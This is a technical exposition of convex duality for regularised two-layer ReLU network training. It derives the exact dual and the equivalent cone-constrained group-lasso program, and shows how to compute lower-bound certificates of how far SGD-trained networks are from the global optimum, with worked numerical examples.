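# Convex duality for neural network training: how far SGD solutions are from the global optimum

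## The training problem and what a suboptimality certificate is

Convex duality, a technique from optimisation theory, pairs a minimisation problem with a second problem, its dual, whose values never exceed the minimum of the first. Researchers have applied it to neural network training, mostly since 2020, because the final value of the objective in a training run does not show how much lower it could have gone. For some networks, especially those with a single hidden layer, the dual problem gives a lower bound on the objective that holds for every choice of weights. The gap between a network's objective value and this bound is a suboptimality certificate, a proven limit on how far that value is above the global minimum.

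### The network and its objective

The standard case is the two-layer ReLU network. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and feeds it to m hidden neurons. Neuron j has its own weight vector uⱼ. It forms the product xᵀuⱼ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This clipping function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, with the notation (t)₊ = max(t, 0). The network then multiplies each neuron's output by an output weight αⱼ and adds everything up:

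f(x) = Σⱼ (xᵀuⱼ)₊ αⱼ, with j running from 1 to m.

Suppose there are n training examples, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, the starting point for most later work on the subject, take training to mean minimising

J = ½ ‖Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊ αⱼ − y‖² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

The first term is the squared loss, which measures how badly the network fits the targets. The second is weight decay, a charge on large weights whose strength β is above zero. The symbol p* stands for the global optimum, the lowest J that any network with m neurons reaches. (Conventions vary. Zeger and Pilanci (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, charge β times the sum of squares, so the same β means twice the penalty there.)

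If J were convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, every point with zero slope would be a global minimum. J is not convex, because it involves clipping and multiplies hidden weights by output weights.

Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) despite this difficulty. At each step, SGD computes the slope of the objective on a small random batch of examples and moves all the weights slightly downhill. Backpropagation computes those slopes, though many papers use the word for gradient training as a whole. At a stationary point, the slope of J is zero (or, at a kink of the ReLU, zero is among the admissible slopes), so first-order information about J gives no direction in which to move. A stationary point may be a global minimum, a local minimum that is lower than everything nearby but not the lowest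 overall, or not a minimum at all.

A network with one neuron, trained on one example (x = 1, y = 2) with β = 1, shows how this goes wrong. Its objective is J = ½((u)₊α − 2)² + ½(u² + α²), and the best weights are u = α = 1, which give p* = 1.5. If training starts with u below zero, the neuron outputs zero, so the squared loss has zero gradient and only weight decay acts. Weight decay shrinks both weights towards zero, and J falls smoothly and levels off at 2, a third above the optimum. The end point is not even a local minimum, since setting both weights to the same small positive number would lower J.

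### Why a flat curve settles nothing

One neuron and one example make an extreme case, but the same doubt applies to larger networks, where a flat training curve looks the same whatever its cause. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, list five possible causes: a global solution, a poor local basin, a part of the network that has stopped contributing, a numerical plateau, or the limit of one optimiser and its schedule.

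A training loss can stop improving well short of the optimum, and further training sometimes reveals this. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence of 16, modulo 17. The loss stayed high for a long time, then dropped abruptly to its optimum. During the plateau, the network already got the first output right, which requires only copying, and its internal weighting of the inputs was improving while the loss barely moved. The main runs used Adam, a variant of SGD, with no weight decay and fresh data at every step, so they differ from the training problem defined above. The plateau was still clearly suboptimal, because the best solution to the task was known in advance.

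Measuring the gradient directly does not justify the habit either, because a small gradient would show only that the weights are near a stationary point, and large networks may not get even that far. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports measurements of the full gradient during training. The gradient shrank under good optimisers for the language model BERT and for an image classifier on the small CIFAR-10 data set, as theory would suggest. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and it grew for a classifier on the much larger ImageNet, while the loss kept falling. A theorem about stationary points therefore needs a further argument before it applies to a network trained in practice.

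The optimum p* is the minimum of the regularised training objective on a fixed data set, and it has no direct bearing on test error, the error on new examples. A network whose objective value is far above p* may predict better than one that attains it. Without weight decay, a squared loss of zero certifies that a network is optimal, because the loss cannot be negative. With weight decay, a perfect fit to the training data is not enough, because the network may still use larger weights than it needs. The minimum is then somewhere above zero, and finding it takes work.

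### Bounds from above and from below

The training objective of any network is an upper bound on p*, since the best network is at least as good. More training, more random starts and better optimisers can reduce this upper bound, but they don't provide a lower bound. If a hundred runs all end at the same value, that may suggest the value is close to p*, but a far better network that gradient methods rarely find could still exist.

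A lower bound needs an argument covering every possible network at once. One route is a relaxation, an easier convex problem built so that its minimum cannot exceed p*. The dual problem is another, and the fact behind it is called weak duality:

every dual value is at most p*.

To prove weak duality, write the problem as minimising f₀(w) over all w that satisfy h(w) = 0. For any vector v of multipliers, let L(w, v) = f₀(w) + vᵀh(w), and let g(v) be the smallest value of L(w, v) over all w, whether or not w satisfies the constraints. If w does satisfy them, the added term is zero, so f₀(w) = L(w, v) ≥ g(v). This holds for every such w, including the best one, so p* ≥ g(v). The proof doesn't use convexity. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the same proof with inequality constraints included and stress that weak duality holds for both convex and non-convex problems.

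The training problem has no constraints as it stands, and for an unconstrained problem this recipe merely returns p* itself, which is true and useless. The remedy, which Boyd and Vandenberghe describe for problems in general, is to introduce a new variable and tie it down with an equation. In the one-neuron example, let z be the network's prediction and require z = (u)₊α. Then

L = ½(z − 2)² + ½(u² + α²) + v(z − (u)₊α).

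Minimising over z gives 2v − ½v². The remaining terms, ½(u² + α²) − v(u)₊α, have minimum zero when v lies between −1 and 1 and are unbounded below otherwise. So each v in that range is feasible, meaning it yields a finite bound, g(v) = 2v − ½v². The bound is 0.875 at v = ½, and at v = 1 it is 1.5, which is exactly p*. The same steps lead to the exact dual of two-layer training with many neurons and examples, though checking that v is feasible becomes the hard part.

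A reader does not need to trust the software that found a lower bound of this type. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) explains that, for non-convex problems in general, one feasible dual point proves the bound, and a reader can verify it by checking the dual constraints and evaluating the dual objective. A numerical solver's reported optimal value is weaker evidence, because a point that slightly violates the constraints may give a number slightly above the true lower bound.

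### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Let d* be the best dual value. Three differences matter here, and authors do not always distinguish them. In particular, they often use "duality gap" for two of them.

| Quantity | Definition | What it depends on | One-neuron example, J = 2 and v = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality | J − p* | the trained network and the problem | 0.5 |
| Duality gap | p* − d* | the problem alone: data, β and width m | 0 |
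| Certified gap | J − g(v) | the trained network and the chosen v | 1.125 |

Suboptimality is what one wants to know. The certified gap is what one can compute. The duality gap enters through the identity

J − d* = (J − p*) + (p* − d*),

so even a perfect solution of the dual problem overstates the network's shortfall by the size of the duality gap. An imperfect solution overstates it further, by d* − g(v). In the example the whole excess comes from that last source: v = ½ is a poor choice, and moving to v = 1 brings the certified gap down from 1.125 to the true 0.5.

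A small certified gap therefore proves that the network is nearly optimal, but a large one proves very little, because it may come from the network, the duality gap or a poor choice of v. Proving that a network is far from optimal requires a better network. Yeganegi and colleagues point out that if a known network of the same architecture has a lower value B, the suboptimality is at least J − B. Together, the two methods bound the suboptimality from both sides: J − B ≤ J − p* ≤ J − g(v).

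### From infinitely wide networks to a finite program

The idea of making network training convex dates back to at least 2005, when Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues published *Convex Neural Networks*. They started from a conjecture, which they neither proved nor refuted, that wide networks reach much the same error whatever their random starting weights. They also considered a network that already contains every possible hidden neuron, so that training only chooses the output weights. The objective is convex in those weights, and a penalty on their absolute size leaves only finitely many neurons in use. For the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, they proved that n + 1 neurons suffice.

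They also had a test for global optimality. Their algorithm adds neurons one at a time and stops when no possible neuron correlates with the remaining errors strongly enough to outweigh its penalty. This stopping condition is very nearly the dual constraint of the later theory. For the threshold neurons they studied, checking it exactly is NP-hard as the input dimension grows, meaning that no efficient general method is known. For two-dimensional inputs, they gave an exact method whose running time grows as n³.

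Bach (2014) extended the approach to ReLU neurons in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, which was published in a journal in 2017. The paper is mainly about how well such networks predict. Adding a neuron remained a non-convex problem. Bach found no relaxation strong enough to give a provably efficient algorithm and left open whether one exists.

Pilanci and Ergen replaced the infinite collection of neurons with a finite one. On n fixed examples, a ReLU neuron can be active only on certain subsets of them, and for each such activation pattern its output is a linear function of its weights. Treating the patterns one by one gives a convex program of finite size. They proved that its optimal value equals p* once the network has at least m* neurons, a critical width of at most n + 1. The best exact method known before this was a brute-force search whose running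 time grows like 2ᵐn^(dm). Their program can be solved in time polynomial in n when the rank of the data matrix is fixed, though the time is still exponential in that rank.

The same paper briefly mentions a certificate for SGD in the last sentence of Remark 3.3, which notes that the dual of the convex program can bound the suboptimality of any solution to the original problem, such as one found by backpropagation. The experiments in the main text take a more direct approach, solving the convex program and plotting SGD against it.

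### What could count as evidence

Work since then bears on SGD's distance from the optimum in four ways, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

Theorems can show that the duality gap is zero, or that gradient methods cannot get stuck at a bad solution, for every data set that meets the stated conditions. Their weakness is that those conditions may require more neurons than people use or an algorithm that differs from SGD.

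A computed lower bound applies to only one data set and one value of β. Zeger and Pilanci mention one way to compute such bounds, the semidefinite relaxations of Prakhya and co-authors, which are convex problems over matrices. A bound close to J means the network is nearly optimal, but a bound far below J could mean either that the network is suboptimal or that the bound is loose.

Direct comparisons run SGD and a convex solver on the same data. If the solver solves the full program and the network is wide enough, the difference between the two objective values is SGD's suboptimality, up to numerical error. If the solver can handle only a sample of the activation patterns, its value, like SGD's, is only an upper bound on the full program's optimum. A solver value below SGD's can still show that SGD was suboptimal, but an equal or higher one doesn't show how far SGD is from the optimum.

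Larger networks with no exact dual can be audited instead. The auditor tries to construct a better network of the same architecture and evaluates it on the same objective. If the new network achieves a better objective value, the difference is a lower bound on the original network's suboptimality. If the auditor finds no better network, the audit shows only that the original passed those particular tests. Yeganegi and colleagues allow a conclusion about the global optimum only with a separate proof that the tests cover every way the network could improve.

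## Deriving the exact convex dual of two-layer ReLU training

For one neuron and one training example, a few lines of algebra gave a lower bound equal to p*. Pilanci and Ergen proved that such a bound exists for any data set, provided the network is wide enough. They first take the dual of the training problem, which gives a lower bound. They then take the dual of that dual, which is a finite convex program, and convert its solution into a network whose objective value equals the bound. Since p* is the lowest objective value any network can reach and the bound is at most p*, the bound and the network's objective value must both equal p*.

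Two training examples are enough to illustrate every step. The first is the earlier example, x = 1 with y = 2, and the second is its mirror image, x = −1 with y = 2. β is still 1. A ReLU neuron with weight u is active on the first example if u is positive and on the second if u is negative, so no neuron is active on both. The best network with one neuron has J = 3.5, with 1.5 from the example it fits and 2 from the one it is inactive on. Two neurons, one for each example, reach J = 3.

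### Rescaling the neurons

Multiplying a neuron's hidden weights uⱼ by a positive number γ and dividing its output weight αⱼ by γ leaves the network's output unchanged, because (γt)₊ = γ(t)₊. The penalty does change, and the inequality

½(‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²) ≥ ‖uⱼ‖ |αⱼ|

shows how far it can fall. Equality holds when ‖uⱼ‖ = |αⱼ|, and some γ always achieves this balance. An optimal network therefore pays β‖uⱼ‖|αⱼ| for each neuron. A second rescaling makes every hidden weight vector one unit long and moves all the size into the output weights:

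p* = min over ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1 and α of ½‖Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊ αⱼ − y‖² + β Σⱼ |αⱼ|.

Writing ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1 instead of ‖uⱼ‖ = 1 makes no difference, since a shorter uⱼ only forces a larger αⱼ. The new penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the output weights, the sum of their absolute values. With the hidden weights held fixed, what remains is the lasso, a standard convex regression problem in which the penalty tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. (With Zeger and Pilanci's doubled penalty, this step produces 2β. Their convex program has β there, which is a slip.)

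Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, consider this step essential. They state that Lagrange duality applied directly to the weight-decay objective does not lead to a strong dual, meaning one whose best value equals p*. They call this easy to verify but give no calculation, and for two layers the calculation points the other way. If the predictions enter as a separate variable, as in the one-neuron example, each neuron adds to the Lagrangian the term

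(β/2)(‖u‖² + α²) − α vᵀ(Xu)₊.

Its minimum over u and α is zero if |vᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β‖u‖ for every u, and minus infinity otherwise. The rescaled problem below leads to the same condition on v. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) take the dual of the weight-decay form directly in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* and get the same dual problem.

Rescaling is optional for two-layer networks, but it exposes the lasso structure. Deeper networks need rescaling or a similar step because a product of three or more weights grows faster than a sum of squares as the weights increase, so the direct dual gives only a trivial bound.

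### Dualising over the output weights

Hold the hidden weights fixed and let z be the vector of predictions, tied down by z = Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ. The multiplier v has one entry for each training example, and the Lagrangian is

L = ½‖z − y‖² + β Σⱼ |αⱼ| + vᵀ(z − Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ).

The minimum over z is at z = y − v and contributes vᵀy − ½‖v‖², or equivalently ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − v‖². At the optimum, v is therefore the vector of residuals, the targets minus the predictions.

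Each output weight contributes β|αⱼ| − αⱼvᵀ(Xuⱼ)₊. If |vᵀ(Xuⱼ)₊| is at most β, the penalty outweighs anything the neuron could gain, and the minimum is zero at αⱼ = 0. If it is larger than β, a growing αⱼ of the right sign drives the expression to minus infinity. The lasso is convex and its only constraint is a linear equation, so this dualisation loses nothing:

p* = min over ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1 of [ max over v of −½‖y − v‖² + ½‖y‖², subject to |vᵀ(Xuⱼ)₊| ≤ β for j = 1, …, m ].

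### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

In this expression the hidden weights come first, and v then has to satisfy only the m constraints that belong to them. Reversing the order can lower the value but never raise it, because v must now be fixed before the hidden weights are known. One hidden weight vector that violates the constraint would send the value to minus infinity, so v has to satisfy the constraint for all of them. The result is the dual problem:

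d* = max over v of −½‖y − v‖² + ½‖y‖², subject to |vᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The dual has n unknowns and infinitely many constraints. Each constraint confines v to the region between two parallel hyperplanes, so the feasible set is convex, and the best v is the feasible point nearest to y. Zeger and Pilanci leave out the constant ½‖y‖². This doesn't change the best v, but the dual value is then never positive, so it gives no useful lower bound on p*.

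The constraint requires that, for every neuron with hidden weights of length one, the inner product of its outputs with v is at most β in absolute value. If the weight decay β is large enough that y itself satisfies this constraint, then v = y is the best choice, d* is ½‖y‖², and the network with all weights at zero is already optimal.

The width m does not appear in the dual problem, so d* is a lower bound for a network of any width, while p* falls or stays level as neurons are added. For the two mirrored examples, the constraint reduces to |v₁| ≤ 1 and |v₂| ≤ 1. The best choice is v = (1, 1), which gives d* = 4 − 1 = 3. The duality gap is zero with two neurons, where p* is also 3, and 0.5 with one neuron, where p* is 3.5.

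### Splitting the constraint by activation pattern

Infinitely many constraints are awkward to handle, but on a fixed data set they fall into finitely many groups. For a hidden weight vector u, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example where xᵢᵀu ≥ 0 and a 0 for every other example. This is the neuron's activation pattern, and it turns the ReLU into a matrix product: (Xu)₊ = DXu. List the possible patterns as D₁, …, D_P. The weight vectors compatible with pattern Dᵢ form a cone,

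Kᵢ = {u : (2Dᵢ − I)Xu ≥ 0}.

The matrix 2Dᵢ − I has +1 for the active examples and −1 for the others, so the inequality only requires that every product xᵀu has the right sign. Inside one cone, the neuron's output is a linear function of u. The dual constraint therefore becomes 2P separate conditions, one for each pattern and each sign of v:

max of ±vᵀDᵢXu over u in Kᵢ with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 is at most β.

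Each of these is a small convex problem, a linear function maximised over a slice of a ball. Its own dual replaces the maximum by the existence of one suitable vector. For the plus sign, the condition holds exactly when some λ with no negative entries satisfies

‖XᵀDᵢv + Xᵀ(2Dᵢ − I)λ‖ ≤ β.

For the minus sign, −v replaces v. The dual problem is now a second-order cone program, a standard convex problem with linear constraints and bounds on Euclidean norms, for which reliable solvers exist.

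The size of this problem depends on P. Each example xᵢ defines a hyperplane xᵢᵀu = 0 through the origin of weight space, and a neuron's pattern changes only when u crosses one of these hyperplanes. So P is the number of regions into which n such hyperplanes cut the space. A classical result bounds it by

P ≤ 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k) ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r, with k running from 0 to r − 1.

Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1, e is about 2.718, and r is the rank of X, the number of independent directions in the data. The input dimension d affects the bounds only through r, because Xu depends only on the component of u along those directions. The first inequality becomes an equality when the examples have no special alignment.

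Zeger and Pilanci work through a data set of three points in the plane, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). Three points have 2³ = 8 conceivable on-off patterns. Writing u = (a, b), the first two points are active when a + b ≥ 0 and the third when a ≥ 0, which leaves four:

| Pattern on (2, 2), (3, 3), (1, 0) | Hidden weights that produce it | Neuron's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | a + b ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0 | 2(a + b), 3(a + b), a |
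| 1, 1, 0 | a + b ≥ 0 and a < 0 | 2(a + b), 3(a + b), 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | a + b < 0 and a ≥ 0 | 0, 0, a |
| 0, 0, 0 | a + b < 0 and a < 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last pattern contributes nothing to the predictions, so Zeger and Pilanci count three patterns. The number is small because (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on one line through the origin, so any neuron is active on both or neither.

Points without such an alignment allow more patterns. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, list six for the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which is the maximum for n = 3 and r = 2. The other two of the eight combinations are impossible because the third point is the sum of the first two, so it cannot be active when both are inactive, or inactive when both are active.

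A bias term, a constant that each neuron adds before clipping, is equivalent to an extra column of ones in X. Ergen and Pilanci note that this raises the rank by at most one. In the collinear example, a bias separates (2, 2) from (3, 3). With weights (1, 1) and bias −5, the neuron's value before clipping is −1 for the first point and 1 for the second. The three extended rows are linearly independent, so all eight patterns become possible.

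### The second dual: a group lasso

The dual problem is now finite, and v = 0 satisfies all of its conditions with room to spare, because β is positive. By a standard theorem (Slater's condition), its optimal value therefore equals that of its own dual. To form that second dual, attach a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to the condition for pattern i with +v, and a multiplier λᵢ′ ≥ 0 to the one with −v. These are single numbers, unlike the vector λ above. The Lagrangian is

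vᵀy − ½‖v‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ(β − max vᵀDᵢXu) + Σᵢ λᵢ′(β − max(−vᵀDᵢXu)),

with every inner maximum taken over u in Kᵢ and ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negated expression. Each pattern therefore introduces two vectors to minimise over, uᵢ for the plus sign and uᵢ′ for the minus sign. The expression is concave in v and linear in these vectors, which range over closed, bounded, convex sets. By Sion's minimax theorem, we can therefore swap the maximum over v and the minimum over the vectors without changing the value.

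Now set aᵢ = λᵢuᵢ and bᵢ = λᵢ′uᵢ′. The terms that contain v are

vᵀ(y − Σᵢ DᵢX(aᵢ − bᵢ)) − ½‖v‖²,

and their maximum over v is ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(aᵢ − bᵢ) − y‖², the squared loss again. What is left is β times the sum of all the multipliers. Since uᵢ has length at most one, λᵢ is at least ‖aᵢ‖, and the minimum sets the two equal. This gives the convex program:

d* = min over aᵢ, bᵢ in Kᵢ of ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(aᵢ − bᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

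The program fits a separate linear model for each activation pattern and adds up their predictions. The vector aᵢ stands for neurons with pattern i and a positive output weight, and bᵢ for those with a negative output weight. Zeger and Pilanci's three points have three useful patterns, two signs and two coordinates, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 unknowns.

This problem is a group lasso with the added constraint that each vector stay in its cone. Because the penalty uses unsquared norms, it has a kink at zero, and the optimum typically sets most of the vectors to exactly zero. This preference for few neurons is hard to see in the original objective, whose squared penalty is smooth.

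### From the program back to a network

The steps so far show that the program's value is d*, a lower bound on p*. It remains to find a network that attains it. Pilanci and Ergen construct one from an optimal solution of the program. Each non-zero aᵢ becomes a neuron with

u = aᵢ / √‖aᵢ‖ and α = √‖aᵢ‖,

and each non-zero bᵢ becomes a neuron with u = bᵢ / √‖bᵢ‖ and α = −√‖bᵢ‖.

The cone constraint matters here. Because aᵢ lies in Kᵢ, the neuron really has activation pattern Dᵢ, and its contribution (Xu)₊α equals DᵢXaᵢ, as in the program. Without the constraint, the program could use a linear model on examples where no ReLU neuron would behave that way. The penalties match too: ‖u‖² and α² both equal ‖aᵢ‖, so weight decay charges (β/2)(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖aᵢ‖) = β‖aᵢ‖. The network's objective value J is therefore the program's value, and

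d* ≤ p* ≤ J = d*.

All the inequalities must be equalities. For the mirrored examples, the program's optimal solution has a₁ = 1 for the pattern with only x = 1 active and a₂ = −1 for the pattern with only x = −1 active. The formulas turn these into two neurons with hidden weights 1 and −1 and output weights of 1. This is the network with J = 3.

The construction uses one neuron for each non-zero vector in the solution. Any extra neurons can have zero weights, but if the network has too few, p* ≤ J no longer follows. The critical width m* is therefore the number of non-zero vectors in the sparsest optimal solution of the program.

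### Why n + 1 neurons are enough

The program can have an enormous number of patterns, but m* never exceeds n + 1 because, by Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of those points.

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci apply the theorem as follows. Take an optimal network with many neurons and let t = Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖|αⱼ| be its total size, so that its penalty is βt. For each neuron, define the point

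zⱼ = ±t (Xuⱼ/‖uⱼ‖)₊, with the sign of αⱼ.

The vector zⱼ contains the predictions the network would make on the n examples if neuron j received the whole budget t. The actual predictions are Σⱼ cⱼzⱼ, where cⱼ = ‖uⱼ‖|αⱼ|/t is the neuron's share of the budget. The shares add up to 1, so the predictions are a weighted average of points in n-dimensional space. At most n + 1 of those points, with new weights, are enough to give the same average. We can therefore keep only the corresponding neurons and use the new weights as their shares. The penalty doesn't change, because the new shares also add up to 1.

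Pilanci and Ergen state the limit as n in one place and n + 1 in another. Both are correct. At an optimum with zero duality gap, every neuron in use satisfies the dual constraint with equality, so vᵀzⱼ = βt for all of them. The points zⱼ therefore lie in a common hyperplane of dimension n − 1, where n points are enough by Carathéodory's theorem. The mirrored examples show that n is sometimes necessary.

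Often m* is much smaller than the general limit of n + 1. For the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with targets 1, 0 and 0 and β = 0.1, Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci found an optimal solution with a single non-zero vector, about (0.86, −0.79), so one neuron is enough, although the limit is four. In practice m* is unknown until someone solves the program, and the safe width of n + 1 means tens of thousands of neurons for a data set with tens of thousands of examples. At widths below m*, the dual value is still a lower bound on p* but no longer equals it.

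### The same program without duality

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci also derive the convex program more briefly, without using a dual problem. They start from any network with balanced neurons, so that the penalty is β Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖|αⱼ|. They then replace each group of neurons that share an activation pattern and the sign of their output weight with the single vector Σⱼ |αⱼ|uⱼ.

This vector is still in Kᵢ, because a convex cone contains all sums of its members. The predictions do not change, because all the merged neurons apply the same linear map DᵢX. The penalty cannot rise, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Every network therefore corresponds to a feasible point of the program with an equal or lower objective value. The construction in the previous subsections gives the converse, from program to network. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*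 (2026), a paper on networks with a limit on how sharply their output can change, allows repeated patterns in its program and notes that merging makes the repetition nearly harmless under ordinary weight decay.

The merging argument is easier to check than the exchange of minima and maxima, and it independently confirms that the program's value is a lower bound at every width. Duality also provides the vector v, which is needed to construct certificates for trained networks.

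### What an exact solution costs

The program has 2dP unknowns and 2nP linear inequalities. For standard interior-point solvers, Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time by

O(d³r³(n/r)^(3r)).

For a fixed rank r this is polynomial in n, but the exponent is 3r. The next table shows the effect for three ranks. The pattern counts are the largest possible for n = 1,000, calculated from the exact formula.

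| Rank r | Largest number of patterns, n = 1,000 | Growth of the time bound when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 64-fold |
| 9 | about 5 × 10¹⁹ | about 130 million-fold |
| 100 | about 10¹³⁹ | about 2 × 10⁹⁰-fold |

An exact solution is realistic at r = 2. With two-dimensional inputs, the program has 8,000 unknowns, and two inequalities are enough to describe each cone in the plane. The time bound is far too pessimistic here because it uses the simplified count 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r, which allows for over seven million patterns when at most 2,000 exist.

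Rank 9 is Pilanci and Ergen's example of a practical case. A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every patch of an image, and a 3 × 3 filter covers only nine numbers at a time, so r is at most 9 whatever the size of the image. The theory gives a polynomial-time algorithm here, but its running time grows as the 27th power of n, and n is larger than the number of images because each patch counts as a separate example. Nobody can list 5 × 10¹⁹ patterns, let alone optimise over them. At rank 100, which is modest for real data, the number of patterns has about 140 digits.

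A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle altogether. Ergen and Pilanci cite a hardness result showing that, unless P = NP, the exponential dependence on the input dimension is unavoidable even for two neurons. Zeger and Pilanci add that training without weight decay is NP-hard even when the dimension is fixed. This second result does not apply to the convex program, because the program includes weight decay and assumes a width of at least m*.

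Extra structure can reduce the number of patterns. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most of a network's weights are zero. A neuron that uses only a few inputs behaves as if the data had low rank, so far fewer patterns are possible. The paper reports that this makes exact convex optimisation feasible for large data sets. Without such an assumption, researchers usually solve the program on a sample of the patterns, so its value is no longer guaranteed to equal p*.

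### Other losses and activation functions

Squared loss enters the derivation only through the minimum over the predictions z. For any other convex loss ℓ(z, y), the minimum of ℓ(z, y) + vᵀz takes its place, and the dual problem becomes

d* = max over v of −ℓ*(−v), subject to |vᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The Fenchel conjugate of the loss is ℓ*(s) = max over z of sᵀz − ℓ(z, y). In their appendix on general losses, Pilanci and Ergen write −ℓ*(v) because they attach the multiplier with the opposite sign. The constraint is the same for v and −v, so the optimal value does not change. The only change to the convex program is that ℓ replaces the squared loss in the first term. The activation patterns, the cones, the penalty and the formulas for the neurons stay the same.

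Some losses add restrictions on v. The hinge loss for classification, with targets of +1 or −1, is max(0, 1 − yᵢzᵢ) for each example. Its dual maximises yᵀv subject to the usual neuron constraint and to 0 ≤ yᵢvᵢ ≤ 1 for every i. A v outside those limits gives no finite bound, even if it satisfies the neuron constraint. For a differentiable loss, the optimal v is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions, which for squared loss is again the vector of residuals.

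Ergen and Pilanci extend the program to other activation functions made of two straight pieces that meet at zero, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant κ instead of setting them to zero. The diagonal matrices then contain κ where the ReLU version has 0, and the signs of the products xᵢᵀu still define the cones.

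## Computing a certificate for a trained network

Any feasible dual vector v gives a lower bound on p*, so certifying a trained network requires finding a v whose bound is close to p*. The vector of the network's residuals is one candidate. For a wide enough network at the optimum, this vector is the best v, and a well-trained network should have residuals close to the optimal ones. They may violate the dual constraint, but shrinking them by a common factor makes them feasible.

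### From residuals to a lower bound

Let r = y − f(X) be the residual vector of the trained network on the whole training set. (Earlier, r stood for the rank of X.) The certificate takes four steps:

1. Find M, the largest value of |rᵀ(Xu)₊| over all hidden weight vectors u of length one.
2. Set s = min(1, β/M) and v = s·r.
3. Compute the dual value g(v) = vᵀy − ½‖v‖².
4. Subtract it from J. The result is the certified gap.

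The vector v is feasible because |vᵀ(Xu)₊| = s|rᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ sM ≤ β for every unit vector u. By weak duality, the dual objective at v is therefore a lower bound on the global optimum. This holds whether the weights came from SGD, Adam or a guess, and even if training has not converged.

At a stationary point the certified gap has a simple form. Scaling both weights of a neuron up by the same small percentage must leave J unchanged to first order, which gives

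rᵀ(Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ = (β/2)(‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

Summing over the neurons gives rᵀf(X) = R, where R is the network's total penalty. Substituting y = r + f(X) into the dual value then gives

J − g(v) = ½(1 − s)²‖r‖² + (1 − s)R.

The gap is zero when s = 1 and grows as M rises above β. At a stationary point, M cannot be below β unless all the weights are zero, because any neuron in use reaches β exactly.

Training code often minimises an average loss, (1/2n)‖f(X) − y‖², plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. Multiplying by n gives the objective J with β = nλ, and a certificate computed with the wrong β is invalid. For another convex loss ℓ, r becomes the negative gradient of ℓ with respect to the predictions, and the dual value becomes −ℓ*(−v). Some losses, such as the hinge loss, place extra constraints on v. Shrinking v preserves these constraints because they define a convex set that contains zero.

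### A worked example

Suppose a network with one input and no bias is trained with β = 0.5 on two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = −1 with y = 1. As in the earlier mirrored examples, no neuron is active on both, so training splits into two separate lasso problems. In each, the optimal prediction is closer to zero than the target by β, which gives predictions of 1.5 and 0.5. The loss is then 0.25 and the penalty is 1, so p* = 1.25 for any network with at least two neurons.

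Suppose training ended with every hidden weight positive. All the neurons are then off at x = −1, so the best predictions such a network can make are 1.5 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. Its loss is 0.625 and its penalty 0.75, so J = 1.375. The gradient is zero because the example at x = −1 contributes nothing to it and the fit at x = 1 already balances loss against penalty. The true suboptimality is 0.125.

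The residuals are r = (0.5, 1). In one dimension there are only two hidden weights of length one. The choice u = 1 gives 0.5 and u = −1 gives 1, so M = 1. Hence s = 0.5, v = (0.25, 0.5), and

g(v) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − ½(0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.84375.

The certified gap is 1.375 − 0.84375 = 0.53125, more than four times the true gap. Scaling gives a loose bound here because it halves both residuals, although only the second was too large. The feasible set is the square |v₁| ≤ 0.5, |v₂| ≤ 0.5, and its nearest point to y is (0.5, 0.5). This point gives a dual value of 1.25 and a certified gap of 0.125, which equals the true gap.

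| Vector v | Where it comes from | Feasible? | g(v) | J − g(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | residuals, unscaled | no | 1.375 | 0, not a valid bound |
| (0.25, 0.5) | residuals scaled with M = 1 | yes | 0.84375 | 0.53125 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | solution of the dual problem | yes | 1.25 | 0.125 |

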